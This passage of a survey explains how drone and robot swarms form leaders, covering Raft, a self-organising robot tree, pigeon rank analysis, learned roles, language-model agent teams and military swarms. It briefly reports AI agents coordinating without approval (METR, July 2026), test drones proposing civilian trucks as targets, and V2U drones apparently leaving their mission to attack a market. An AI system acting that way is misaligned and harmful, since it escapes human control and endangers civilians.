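Another option is for drones 1 to 5 to remove the other four from the group while all five are still flying, which reduces the quorum to three of five. They could then lose two more drones and still elect a leader. Raft makes this change in two stages, because the drones can't all switch to the new membership list at the same instant. During the first stage, every decision needs a majority of the old list and a separate majority of the new one, so the drones can't elect different leaders under the two lists. Drones 6 to 9 still count nine members, so they can't elect a leader of their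 own. But if the group of five is later destroyed, the four survivors will stay leaderless until someone changes their list. A person or a further rule also has to decide when to remove the four drones. The decision has to come before any of the five crashes, because after that only four of the old nine can approve the change.

Whether two leaders are worse than none depends on the task. As with duplicated assignments, two leaders do little harm in a search but may do serious harm in a strike, especially if they act on different versions of an order. Designers can also set different rules for different decisions within one mission. Each group might have a local leader that assigns search strips, while any irreversible action still needs five votes. If the group may end up with no leader, the designers must specify what each drone does then, such as finishing its strip and flying home.

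All of this assumes that failed units simply stop, which a Byzantine unit need not do.

### A chain of command with several levels

Raft produces one leader and a group of equal followers, and the leader signals each follower directly. This becomes difficult when some drones are out of the leader's range or the group is large. A team at the Université Libre de Bruxelles designed a swarm that builds a chain of command with several levels. Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues described it in a preprint, *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, in January 2024 and published a version under the same title in *Science Robotics* that November.

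The structure is a tree. The robot at the top is the "brain". Every other robot has one parent above it and may have children below it. Robots send what they sense up the tree and movement instructions down it, and each communicates only with nearby robots. The tree forms as follows:

1. Each robot starts as the brain of its own one-robot group. It carries a target structure, which lists the posts to fill, the type of robot for each and where each robot should be relative to its parent.
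2. When two robots come into view of each other, both try to recruit. They compare a number that stands for the quality of their groups. By default this is random, but designers can use the number of robots in each group instead. The robot with the lower number becomes the child of the other and brings along any robots below it.
3. The brain gives each child the part of the target structure that belongs below it. The child then recruits robots for that part and divides it again among its own children.
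4. Parents keep matching robots to posts according to their positions and how many robots they have below them. A parent can replace a child with a better match or hand it to another robot in the tree.
5. If a link breaks, the lower robot becomes the brain of a new group and keeps the robots below it. If a brain fails, the nearest robot takes its place.

In the nine-drone search, the target structure might have one relay drone at the top, two relays below it and three camera drones below each lower relay. Suppose drone 7 draws 0.62, drone 8 draws 0.91 and drone 9 draws 0.35. Drone 7 meets drone 9 first and becomes its parent, then meets drone 8 and becomes drone 8's child. The target structure puts both lower relays directly under the top one, so drone 7 hands drone 9 up to drone 8. The two lower relays then recruit the cameras.

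This design keeps a leader in each part of a divided swarm, but nothing stops the parts from pursuing different plans until they reunite. When the ridge cuts the tree, the part without the brain gets a new one without a vote. When the two parts meet again, the brains compare numbers and one gives up its role.

The preprint's algorithm also has no equivalent of Raft's committed orders. A robot that loses its parent goes back to its initial settings. If the commander has changed the mission since launch, a cut-off group could return to the old plan unless the designers add a way to store the new one.

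### What the nervous-system trials found

Zhu and colleagues tested the design with small quadcopters and wheeled ground robots in an indoor arena. The robots had no global positioning and no remote control station. There were five kinds of mission:

- Robots that started separately had to form a single tree.
- A formed group had to cross a field of obstacles without breaking any links.
- A group had to pass through a narrowing corridor by rearranging itself into a line.
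- A group had to find two openings in a wall and go through the larger one. The robots that detected the openings voted, and the first robot to propose the winning one became the new brain.
- A group had to send out a rescue party to find a lost robot and bring it back.

Each mission had at least five trials with real robots. Most of these trials used eight robots and some used twelve, and the robots completed the mission in every one. Simulated trials of the same missions used up to 75 robots.

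Zhu and colleagues' main measure was the average difference between each robot's actual distance from the brain and its distance in the target structure. In larger simulated groups, this error stayed below half a metre once the tree had formed. The average error with real robots differed from that in matching simulations by less than half a metre, and usually by less than a quarter of a metre.

Group size was a bigger problem. In simulated tests of tree formation, every group of up to 125 robots finished within 500 seconds. Between 125 and 220 robots, about 5% of trials missed a time limit that increased with group size. From 220 to 250 robots, about 20% missed it, even though the largest groups had 25 minutes. These results do not support the statement in the preprint's discussion that all missions with up to 250 robots succeeded. Groups of more than 125 robots were tested only on forming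 a tree, and some failed to do so in time.

In demonstrations with real robots, the team also made the brain fail, and another member of the group took over immediately. In five further trials, randomly chosen robots shut down permanently during the corridor mission. The rest continued whenever at least one quadcopter and one ground robot still worked. In one trial, both quadcopters failed. Any robot can in principle hold any post, but the ground robots had no sensors of their own in these experiments, so they couldn't take over and the mission stopped.

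In simulations with 65 robots, each robot had a one-third or two-thirds chance of failing. The survivors rebuilt a tree in every trial, although in some trials broken robots trapped working ones and kept them from finishing. The researchers also cut all radio links, or blinded all the robots, in outages that lasted half a second, one second or 30 seconds. The tree formed again each time and left behind no more than three robots. Recovery time depends partly on the depth of the tree, because the identity of a new brain spreads by only one link per time step.

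### Why extra levels cost accuracy

A deeper tree also makes the robots less accurate when they move. In the preprint's basic control rule, a follower's speed is proportional to its distance from its assigned place:

follower's speed = k × gap

Here k is a number the designers choose. If the parent moves at a steady speed v, the gap grows until the follower is moving just as fast, which happens when the gap equals v/k. A robot at the next level has the same gap behind its own parent, so its total lag behind the brain is 2v/k. At level L the lag is L × v/k.

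With k = 5 per second and a speed of 10 metres per second, each level adds two metres of lag, so a drone three levels below the brain is six metres out of place. This calculation leaves out radio delays, which would increase the lag. If parents also send their own speed and it arrives without delay, the followers can match it and the steady lag disappears. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding this information to the design but did not use it in the main trials.

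### Guides and workers

The nervous-system trials show that robots can build a hierarchy, but not whether it improves their performance. Varadharajan, Soma and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* by simulating robots that had to find radiation sources and bring at least ten robots to each one. "Workers" were cheap and tolerated radiation, but had only short-range sensors and made no maps. "Guides" could sense further and make maps, but cost more and were sensitive to radiation.

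The study compared three strategies in simulated cities, mazes and forests:

- In a swarm of equals, workers searched on their own. A worker that found a source acted as a beacon to attract others.
- In the hierarchy, guides searched alone, returned to the workers and led them to the source in a chain.
- In the mixed strategy, guides and workers all searched at once and shared what they found.

In the largest environment, the swarm of equals needed 64 robots to succeed every time, while the hierarchy needed 2 guides and 10 workers. Varadharajan and colleagues price 18 guides and 10 workers the same as 64 workers, so one guide costs as much as three workers. The hierarchy therefore costs as much as 16 workers, a quarter of the price of the swarm of equals. This seems to be what they mean by a "400% cost reduction", since a cost can't fall by more than 100%. At these team sizes, the hierarchy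 would stay cheaper until a guide cost 27 times as much as a worker.

The study's search model helps to explain the gap. If robots move at random, the expected time until one reaches a source is

E[X] = 1 / (2ρsv)

where ρ is the number of robots per unit of area, s is how far each can sense and v is its speed. Doubling any of the three halves the expected time. In a swarm of equals, ten workers each have to reach the source. In the hierarchy, one guide has to find it and can then lead the others there. For a square area 120 metres across and a budget of 64 units, the model predicts about 6,000 seconds for the equals and 533 for the hierarchy.

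Guides also have better sensors and maps, so comparing the hierarchy with the swarm of equals does not separate the effect of rank from the effect of equipment. The mixed strategy is a better comparison because it used both types of robot. It found the sources quickly, but many workers got stuck while searching and never arrived. So with the same kinds of robots, it helped to keep the workers back until a guide could lead them. This supports dividing the work in this task, but it is weaker evidence for hierarchy in general, since better navigation might have kept the workers from getting stuck.

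The team also ran tests with real robots. Two guides explored, and groups of four and six workers, smaller than the ten that each simulated source required, followed a guide to a target. The times and the area covered matched the simulations once the team allowed for the usual differences between simulated and real robots.

### Emergent or set by rule?

The hierarchy that Zhu and colleagues call self-organised is not emergent, judged by the three questions from the first section.

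| | Who defined the posts? | Who chose the holders? | What happens when the top unit is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raft | Designers: one leader, and followers | The units, by majority vote | The units elect another if a majority of the full group remains |
| Nervous system | Designers, through the target structure | The units, by comparing numbers and positions | A nearby robot takes over |
| Guides and workers | Designers: two ranks | Designers, when they equipped the robots | Another guide may lead, but a worker can't become a guide |

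Raft and the nervous system both build a hierarchy by rule. In the guide-and-worker study the ranks are fixed, but whichever guide finds a source leads the workers to it. Varadharajan and colleagues leave for future work roles that change with information, task and position.

Zhu and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe their hierarchy as "controllable" and contrast it with earlier swarms, where any ranking was emergent and no one could set it directly. In their trials, designers also worked out each mission's goals and range of possible behaviours in advance.

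The lottery is still a written rule. Its random numbers mean that nobody can know before launch which robot will become the brain, but an engineer can read the rule and work out every possible result. The team could also override the lottery. In the indoor arena, they sometimes gave a robot of their choice the highest possible number so that it would lead and the group would stay away from the edges.

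The design also lets the brain work out the target structure from its surroundings, in which case the exact posts do not exist before launch. This case is harder to classify. The hierarchy is still set by rule, though indirectly, if designers wrote the method for calculating the posts, such as choosing a line when the corridor is narrow, but not if the method came from training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that future brains could use online learning, or neural networks shaped by simulated evolution. If such a brain drew up the posts, an engineer could still read the rules for recruiting and replacing robots, but would find no written rule for who should command whom.

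## Hierarchies that no one specified

In the first section's example, drone 4 came to lead the search although no rule put it in charge. Much of the research on such emergent hierarchies concerns animals and software agents rather than robots.

### Steering a group that cannot identify its leaders

Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated groups in which a few members know where to go. The others don't know who those few are, and nobody sends any signals. At each time step, every member follows the same rules:

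1. If a neighbour is closer than a minimum distance, turn away from it.
2. Otherwise, move towards the neighbours within range and line up with their direction of travel.
3. An informed member, meaning one with a preferred direction, mixes that direction into the result.

The informed member's new heading is the direction of

s + w × g

where s is the direction that the first two rules give, g is the preferred direction and w is the weight the member puts on its own preference. Both s and g have length one. If a drone's neighbours are flying north and it wants to go east, a weight of 0.5 turns it about 27 degrees towards the east, and a weight of 1 turns it 45 degrees. Its neighbours then line up partly with the new heading, and their own neighbours line up with them. The turn spreads through the group although no drone knows who started it.

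The larger the group, the smaller the share of informed members it needs to travel accurately. Couzin and colleagues cite honeybee swarms, where about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest. In simulated groups of 50 with five informed members, giving more weight to the informed members' preferred direction made the group more accurate but also more likely to break apart. This weight mattered much less when only one member was informed, or when 25 were.

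In the simulations, when two equally large factions of informed members preferred slightly different directions, the group took the average. If the directions were far apart, it picked one at random. A majority of six to five was enough to swing a group of 100 towards the larger faction, although no member knew that a majority existed. Averaging can be dangerous for drones, because the average of two good routes around a hill may lead straight into it. Couzin and colleagues found that groups chose one direction at smaller differences if informed members gave their preferred direction more weight when the group was already going their way and less weight otherwise.

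Whether this counts as an emergent hierarchy depends on where the information comes from. If drone 3 is the only one to see a safe river crossing, it leads because of what it saw, and another drone may lead an hour later. But if the commander loads the route into drone 3 before launch, the commander has in effect chosen the leader, even though the other drones can't identify it.

### Inferring rank from who turns first

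An emergent leader has no title in the software, so an observer has to infer its position from behaviour. Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, did this by fitting homing pigeons with GPS loggers that recorded their positions every 0.2 seconds. For each pair of birds, they calculated how well the direction of bird i matched the direction of bird j a short time later:

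C(τ) = average over time of vᵢ(t) · vⱼ(t + τ)

Here v is a bird's direction of travel and τ is the time shift. The product is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The shift that gives the highest average is the delay between the two birds. If the delay is positive, bird i turns first.

The same calculation works for three drones. In this invented recording, all three fly north (N) and then turn east (E).

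| Seconds | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 4 | N | N | E | E | E | E | E | E | E | E |
| Drone 2 | N | N | N | N | E | E | E | E | E | E |
| Drone 5 | N | N | N | N | N | E | E | E | E | E |

Without any shift, drones 4 and 2 have the same heading in eight of ten samples, so the average is 0.8. Drone 4's heading matches drone 2's heading 0.2 seconds later in eight of nine samples. A shift of 0.4 seconds gives eight matches out of eight, and a shift of 0.6 seconds gives six out of seven. The match is best at 0.4 seconds, so drone 2 lags drone 4 by 0.4 seconds. Repeating this for the other pairs gives each drone's average lead over the other two, which determines the ranking.

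| | Lead over drone 4 | Lead over drone 2 | Lead over drone 5 | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 4 | – | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone 2 | −0.4 s | – | 0.2 s | −0.1 s |
| Drone 5 | −0.6 s | −0.2 s | – | −0.4 s |

Drone 4 ranks first, drone 2 second and drone 5 third. A single turn proves little, so a real analysis averages over many.

Ranking by average lead almost always produces some order, even if the delays are pure noise. A better test is whether the leads between pairs are consistent with a single ranking. If drone 4 leads drone 2, drone 2 leads drone 5 and drone 5 leads drone 4, the pairs form a loop and no ranking fits them all. With three drones, random pairings avoid a loop three times out of four, so the lack of a loop is only weak evidence of a hierarchy. With ten birds and a random direction for each of the 45 pairs, the chance of avoiding all loops is about one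 in ten million.

Nagy and colleagues analysed 15 flights by flocks of up to ten pigeons and found no loops in the leadership networks for 12 of them. The networks left out pairs with no clear leader, which makes loops less likely, but the result was still far from what random networks would produce. One bird clearly led the other in 63% of pairs, and the follower lagged by an average of 0.37 seconds. Birds that led on flights around the loft also tended to lead on the way home, and leaders tended to fly near the front.

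It is less clear why those birds led. Each bird made one solo flight home, and higher-ranked birds seemed to take more direct routes, but only after the analysis excluded a bird that had taken a very long detour. Even then, the result was not statistically significant. Nagy and colleagues also stress that the ranks are averages and a bird's influence rises and falls over time.

### How strong the pigeon hierarchy is

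*Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011), a reply to this work, points out that the most common delay between two birds was zero. It concludes that many pairs influence each other and that a strict hierarchy may not fully explain the flock. But the loggers recorded a position only every 0.2 seconds, so some of these zeros may be delays too short to measure.

Ghosh, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks*, studied how the hierarchy changes with flock size. They used tracks from an earlier experiment with flocks of two, four and eight birds and built a model in which one bird's course correction can prompt the others to correct theirs. The chance that the others respond to the bird of rank i is

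Pᵢ = e^(−η(i − 1))

where η measures how steep the hierarchy is. If η is 0, all birds have equal influence. If η is 1, the others respond to the second-ranked bird 37% of the time and to the third-ranked bird 14% of the time. At 0.2, these figures are 82% and 67%.

A model in which every bird had equal influence predicted straighter flights than the real flocks made, so some hierarchy was needed to match the data. But the best-fitting η fell as flocks grew, and the delays between birds showed the same trend. One possible explanation, suggested by Ghosh and colleagues, is that this limits the information each bird has to process. The trend suggests that a clear leader in a test with four drones may have less influence in a swarm of 40.

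Both pigeon analyses also assume that a change in the leader's motion predicts a change in the follower's, an assumption that *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) states explicitly. But one drone's motion can predict another's without causing it. If a gust hits drone 4 and, 0.4 seconds later, drone 2, then drone 4 appears to lead even though drone 2 is not responding to drone 4.

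Another method measures how much one unit's motion improves a prediction of another's. *An information-theoretic approach to infer the underlying interaction domain among elements* (2020) uses transfer entropy, defined as

TE(X→Y) = H(next Y | current Y) − H(next Y | current Y and current X)

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Suppose that drone 2's own heading leaves its next heading a toss-up between left and right, which is one bit of uncertainty. If drone 4's heading settles the question, the transfer entropy from drone 4 to drone 2 is one bit. Subtracting the figure for the opposite direction shows which drone appears to lead. This method can detect relationships more complex than copying a turn after a fixed delay, but the gust could fool it too.

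Engineers can test for causation more directly in machines than biologists can in pigeons. They can order drone 4 to turn when it otherwise would not, and see whether drone 2 follows.

### Roles that units learn in training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Units that train together for a shared score can take on roles that no designer specified.

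For example, drones 1 and 2 must pass through a gap that is wide enough for only one. They score 1 if one goes first and the other follows, and 0 if both go or both wait. If drone 1 goes first with probability p and drone 2 with probability q, their average score is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Drone 1 should go first more often if drone 2 goes first less than half the time, and less often if drone 2 goes first more than half the time. The same rule applies to drone 2. Suppose the random starting probabilities of going first are p = 0.52 for drone 1 and q = 0.49 for drone 2. Training then raises p and lowers q until drone 1 always leads. If the starting values are swapped, drone 2 ends up always leading. In practice, luck in the early trials can also affect which drone ends up leading.

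Both results earn the full score, so a designer who checks only the score can't tell which drone leads. Retraining from a new random start may reverse the roles without changing performance. With nine identical drones that must fly through the gap in single file, all 362,880 possible sequences would score equally well.

Freezing the programs after training removes this source of variation, but it doesn't always determine which drone will lead. Designers often train a single program and copy it to every drone. The copies then differ only in what they observe, and whichever drone is closest to the gap may become the leader.

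*Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, the 2025 paper from the first section, reports a related experiment in which simulated agents learned to push a box together. The researchers measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on the states of the others. The hierarchy that emerged depended partly on the task environment and partly on how the networks were initialised, which fits the example of the gap.

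*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) distinguishes between two measures of influence between trained agents. Social influence is the statistical link between the actions that two agents take. Transfer empowerment is the influence that one agent could have on another, whether or not it exerts that influence. If drone 4 always turns left and drone 2 always follows, social influence is zero because neither drone's behaviour varies. But if drone 2 would also follow drone 4 to the right, drone 4 has one bit of transfer empowerment. An engineer who looks only at flight logs could miss that drone 4 can lead drone 2.

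### Language-model agents without assigned roles

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to process messages and select its next action, such as running code or writing to other agents. Several experiments have let groups of these agents organise themselves.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave teams of agents a shared forum and usually 12 hours to work, but assigned no roles. Their main model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the tasks included speeding up code for graphics processors and locating a source of groundwater pollution. Lasting leaders were rare. In 149 of the 707 team runs, agents wrote at least eight instructions to named teammates, but in only five of those runs did one agent write most of the instructions throughout. All five involved small teams working on the pollution task, where each agent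 could submit an answer only once every two minutes, so teams could benefit from planning who would try what.

Wang and colleagues examined one of these teams in detail. It had five members, and agent 2 wrote 31 of the 56 instructions. Agent 2 started dividing up the work eight minutes after agent 4 found the promising area. The logs show that teammates carried out the steps it assigned. Agent 2 also told agent 4 to hold back, and agent 4's submissions fell by more than half while it waited. The team came fourth out of ten teams of the same size, so there is little sign that the leader helped.

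On three tasks, teams in which one appointed agent assigned all the work scored below both leaderless teams and agents working alone. On the pollution task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average leaderless team scored 76.5. However, the workers in managed teams couldn't communicate with each other, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having a manager from the effect of the workers' inability to communicate.

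Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared several ways of organising agents, using eight models and groups of 4 to 256. The tasks were synthetic office problems, such as planning a security upgrade, and another language model graded the results on a scale up to 1. In a pilot with eight agents, the scores were:

| How the agents organised | Score |
|---|---|
| Agents act in a fixed order, see earlier results and choose their own roles | 0.724 |
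| One agent assigns all the roles | 0.640 |
| Agents announce their intended roles, then decide | 0.510 |
| All agents choose at once, using a record of earlier roles | 0.503 |

The first method also beat the second by 12 to 14% in groups of 16 agents with three stronger models. The best method kept an order that the designer had fixed, and the freest one came last, so these results don't favour removing all structure, despite the paper's title. The effect of self-organisation also varied by model. In a separate test, free choice of roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519.

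Roles seldom carried over from one task to the next. Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names during the experiments. Dochkina reports that hierarchies formed spontaneously but stayed shallow, with about two levels in groups of 64. She measured depth by the longest chain of agents that depended on one another, which is different from a chain of agents giving orders. Roles became more stable when agents built up records of their skills and received work that matched them.

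*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents, so that no agent could solve a problem alone. When 20 agents had to find the largest number in the combined data, nearly all of them sent their results to Agent 0. Nothing in the set-up gave Agent 0 special status, but it was the lowest-numbered agent, which may have made it an obvious choice. The group behaved as if it were following a tail-number rule, although no one had written one. Some of the prompts did hint that the agents might look for a leader, so this is not a pure case of emergence.

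On the hardest problems, runs with an emergent leader never succeeded, while a third of runs without one did. Liu and colleagues think the leader became overloaded. But they counted any agent as a leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages, which shows that others reported to it but not that it directed them. Groups that were already struggling might also have turned to one agent for help.

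| Study | Models and group sizes | Who came to lead | Did the same pattern recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B; teams of 2 to 32 in the forum analysis | Usually no one; in the case studied closely, an organiser who had not made the key discovery | One agent dominated in 5 of 707 runs |
| Dochkina | Eight models; 4 to 256 agents | No lasting leader reported; shallow chains of dependence | Agents usually took new roles for each task |
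| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B; 2 to 100 agents | Agent 0, in the search for the largest number | Unknown, as each configuration ran once |

In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), agents also developed social roles that nobody had programmed, including an altruistic one. But one agent wrote different types of message at different steps, which again suggests that roles shift with the situation.

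Some experiments set a hierarchy by rule, by asking the agents to choose a leader. In one set of results from *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), groups had welfare scores of about 206 with an elected leader, 166 with a fixed leader and 129 with no leader, although groups with a fixed leader survived for less time than groups with none. Leadership can therefore help some groups of agents, and its effect depends on how the leader is selected.

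*AgentsNet* (2025) tests whether agents can elect a leader. After the agents exchange messages, each one states whether it is the leader, and the group passes if exactly one says yes. The test doesn't check whether the other agents know which one is the leader or would follow it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures in groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. One of the seven risk factors it lists is emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that appear only at the level of the group. An emergent leader may reduce miscoordination by settling who does what, but it can also organise the group for purposes that no one approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated without approval during an incident in July 2026.

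### What carries over to military units

Couzin and colleagues suggested that their model could help designers of robot groups. Drones could follow its rules while jamming blocks their radios, because each drone needs only to see those nearby. The same mechanism can produce leaders by accident. Neighbours cannot tell a drone that knows the way from one that keeps pulling east because of a faulty compass, so they may follow either.

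Inferring rank is the method that carries over most directly to drones because it needs only a record of movements, so an enemy could use it too. The pigeons' numbers don't apply to drones, because a delay of 0.37 seconds reflects how birds see and turn, whereas a drone's delay depends on its sensors, radio and airframe.

The example of the gap applies to any identical units that train for a shared score, but real drones are often less interchangeable. If drone 2 has the only thermal camera, training may give it the same role every time, because other arrangements would score lower.

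The experiments with language-model agents are the hardest to apply to a swarm in flight, although some military products now use language models for planning. On Wang and colleagues' forum, the typical gap between a post and a reply was 13 minutes, in which a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers almost 16 kilometres. The teams also kept the best result from many attempts, which isn't possible in a strike. A software agent can switch specialities freely, while a camera drone can act as a radio relay only if it carries the equipment.

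The effects of losing a member also differ. Dochkina removed a central agent from groups of 32 and found that work quality recovered within one round. But every agent in that test had a link to every other, so no single loss could cut the group in two. If drone 7 is the only relay that can reach both sides of a ridge, losing it splits the swarm, regardless of which drone was leading.

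## How much today's military swarms organise themselves

Researchers published the data behind the pigeon flocks and the indoor robots, but armed forces and their suppliers publish much less about their swarms. Outsiders have to rely on press releases, filmed demonstrations and wreckage to learn who defined the posts in a military swarm, who filled them and who can change them during a mission. Many of the answers are makers' claims. For several systems, no public account explains what happens when a leading drone goes down.

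### American trials from 2016 to 2021

In the early American test mentioned in the first section, three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California in October 2016. According to the Pentagon's announcement, the group had no leader, made decisions collectively and adjusted when drones joined or dropped out. If so, the drones divided work much as in the auctions and games described earlier, and had no chain of command to repair.

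The machines had less autonomy in the US Navy's trials of the time. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes one series, SWARM, in which about a dozen boats carried out very simple manoeuvres, and another, LOCUST, in which the movements were choreographed.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran two more ambitious programmes. In CODE, one commander set objectives for up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. DARPA reported after trials in 2018 that the aircraft searched for targets and engaged them together without satellite navigation or reliable communications. OFFSET, which ended in 2021, developed swarms for fighting in cities. Its operators chose tactics from a library, and software assigned robots to carry them out. Raytheon BBN, one of the main contractors, said that a single operator controlled 130 real and 30 simulated machines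 in the final trial.

### Small groups in Gaza and Ukraine

Israel's armed forces used drones in Gaza in 2021 to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in The Straits Times, calls this the first combat drone swarm. The article adds that it is unclear how the drones communicated, so outsiders can't tell which of them, if any, assigned work to the others.

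More is known about Ukraine. Pasika, a system from the company Sine Engineering, handles communications and navigation for first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally flies using video from the onboard camera. The drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. The operator therefore keeps the most important part of task allocation.

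The multi-drone control system from the first section also relies on people and ground software to organise the drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that the system doubled one unit's cargo deliveries within a month, so a group of drones can evidently be useful without organising itself.

Software from Swarmer, another company working in Ukraine, lets the drones decide more. UNITED24 Media, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a common group of one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs. People assign the target area, the reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the other two decide when and how to release their bombs. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, reports the company's claim that its drones also set the order of attack and adapt when one has a low battery. Ukrainian units had carried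 out more than a hundred such operations by September 2025.

In this group, the equipment determines the main roles before launch, because only two of the three drones carry bombs. The drones choose the order of attack, apparently by a rule in the software, but this leaves them little to organise because two bombers can attack in only two orders. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones, which could attack in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders if all of them carried bombs. A good record with three drones is therefore weak evidence that the software would organise 25 well.

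Losing the reconnaissance drone would test the group more than losing a bomber. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes Swarmer's Styx software as able to assign reconnaissance and strike roles and react to losses. The article doesn't explain whether a bomber can take over the reconnaissance drone's job, or what the group does if none can.

### Auterion and Shield AI

A demonstration by the American company Auterion shows more clearly how the operator and drones divide the work. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, describes five quadcopters flying in a V over a farm in Maryland. The operator selected five spots on a tank using the picture from the lead drone's camera, then pressed a button. Each drone steered itself to its own spot over the last 200 metres, and they hit the tank one after another with chalk charges.

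The operator chose the targets, so the software had to decide at most which drone went to which spot. Five drones can be paired with five spots in 120 ways, but the choice matters little when all five spots are on the same tank.

Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, told *The Economist* that drones using Nemyx, the company's swarm software, exchange messages to attack targets in order of priority, and that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. This is a rule for replacing a drone in a task and does not show that the drones can replace a leader.

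The Straits Times suggests that this function may already be in use in Ukraine, but the later Bloomberg report says drones with Auterion's technology operate autonomously there one at a time. Meier's figure of 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine is therefore little evidence of swarming. Auterion's first swarm strike with live explosives took place in Florida, where its drones destroyed three inflatable tanks in a Pentagon competition called Swarm Forge.

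Swarm Forge has also exposed errors. In a June 2026 round, drones proposed attacking civilian pickup trucks parked outside the permitted area, and human commanders rejected the targets. A Pentagon official, who did not name the companies involved, thought the drones had picked out white Chevrolets because they had earlier been trained on white Toyotas in the desert. The official also told Bloomberg that no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon needed.

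Shield AI, another American company, is installing its Hivemind software on LUCAS, an attack drone that costs about $35,000 and is modelled on Iran's Shahed. Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone* reports the company's claim that groups will coordinate and manoeuvre without human intervention, while one operator makes any decision to strike. Shield AI expected to take part in a demonstration in autumn 2026. Hivemind had earlier flown a modified F-16, but a test with one aircraft cannot show how several would divide their roles. The company's description of the LUCAS pilot project does not explain how the drones will divide theirs.

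### The V2U: an order of attack painted on the wings

The Russian V2U, a small attack drone with a warhead of about three kilograms, is the hardest case to classify. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence reports that it can search for and select targets by itself, using a camera and an onboard computer. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), Russia has used it in groups of two to about half a dozen.

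According to an account in The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and the colour marks its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target, an orange one the second most important, and so on. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over the first drone's target. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead of it, it may jump the queue and bring the drones behind it along.

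The first part of this scheme is old. Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, can be fired in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target and the second attacks the next. The V2U adds a rule that depends on what each drone can see.

Suppose that red, orange, yellow and green drones approach four targets, listed here in order of priority: a radar, a gun, a lorry and a car. If all goes well, red hits the radar, orange the gun, yellow the lorry and green the car. If red misses, orange attacks the radar instead. It is unclear from the published account whether another drone then attacks the gun.

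Suppose that smoke hides orange from yellow. Yellow may act as if its turn had come, and green follows because it acts on what yellow does. Orange is still second by colour, but yellow is now leading half the group. Orange and yellow may both attack the gun, or yellow may attack the lorry too early.

The three questions give a different answer for each part of the scheme:

- The designers defined the places in the queue, and people assigned a colour to each drone before launch. This part is a fixed hierarchy.
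- When orange takes over after red's miss, it applies a rule that the designers wrote. This part is set by rule.
- When yellow jumps the queue, nobody has chosen it to lead and no rule is meant to promote it. Its lead comes from the rule for following combined with a blocked view.

The third part resembles an emergent hierarchy, although it doesn't need the repeated interaction that put drone 4 in charge in the first section. It would also be easier to foresee. In a queue of seven drones, each of the six followers either sees the drone before it or doesn't, which makes 64 combinations at any moment, compared with 5,040 possible orders of seven drones. An engineer with the software could test all 64, but Ukrainian forces facing the drones would first have to work out the rule.

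### How good the V2U evidence is

The account of V2U drones attacking in an order set by their colours comes from one article, which does not name a source for it. Other reports support parts of the account. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, said that the colours help the drones to recognise each other and stay in formation, but in the reports that Long War Journal cites he did not say that they set an order of attack. Ukrainian military intelligence did not say whether the V2U can swarm.

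*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes six or seven drones flying at staggered heights to keep each other in view. If air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. CSIS infers that the drones coordinate by recognising wing markings, but says it cannot confirm this.

The best-known incident happened in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Beskrestnov's report that seven V2U drones formed a circle above the village and then dived towards cars and people at the market. CSIS thinks the group decided to leave its planned mission.

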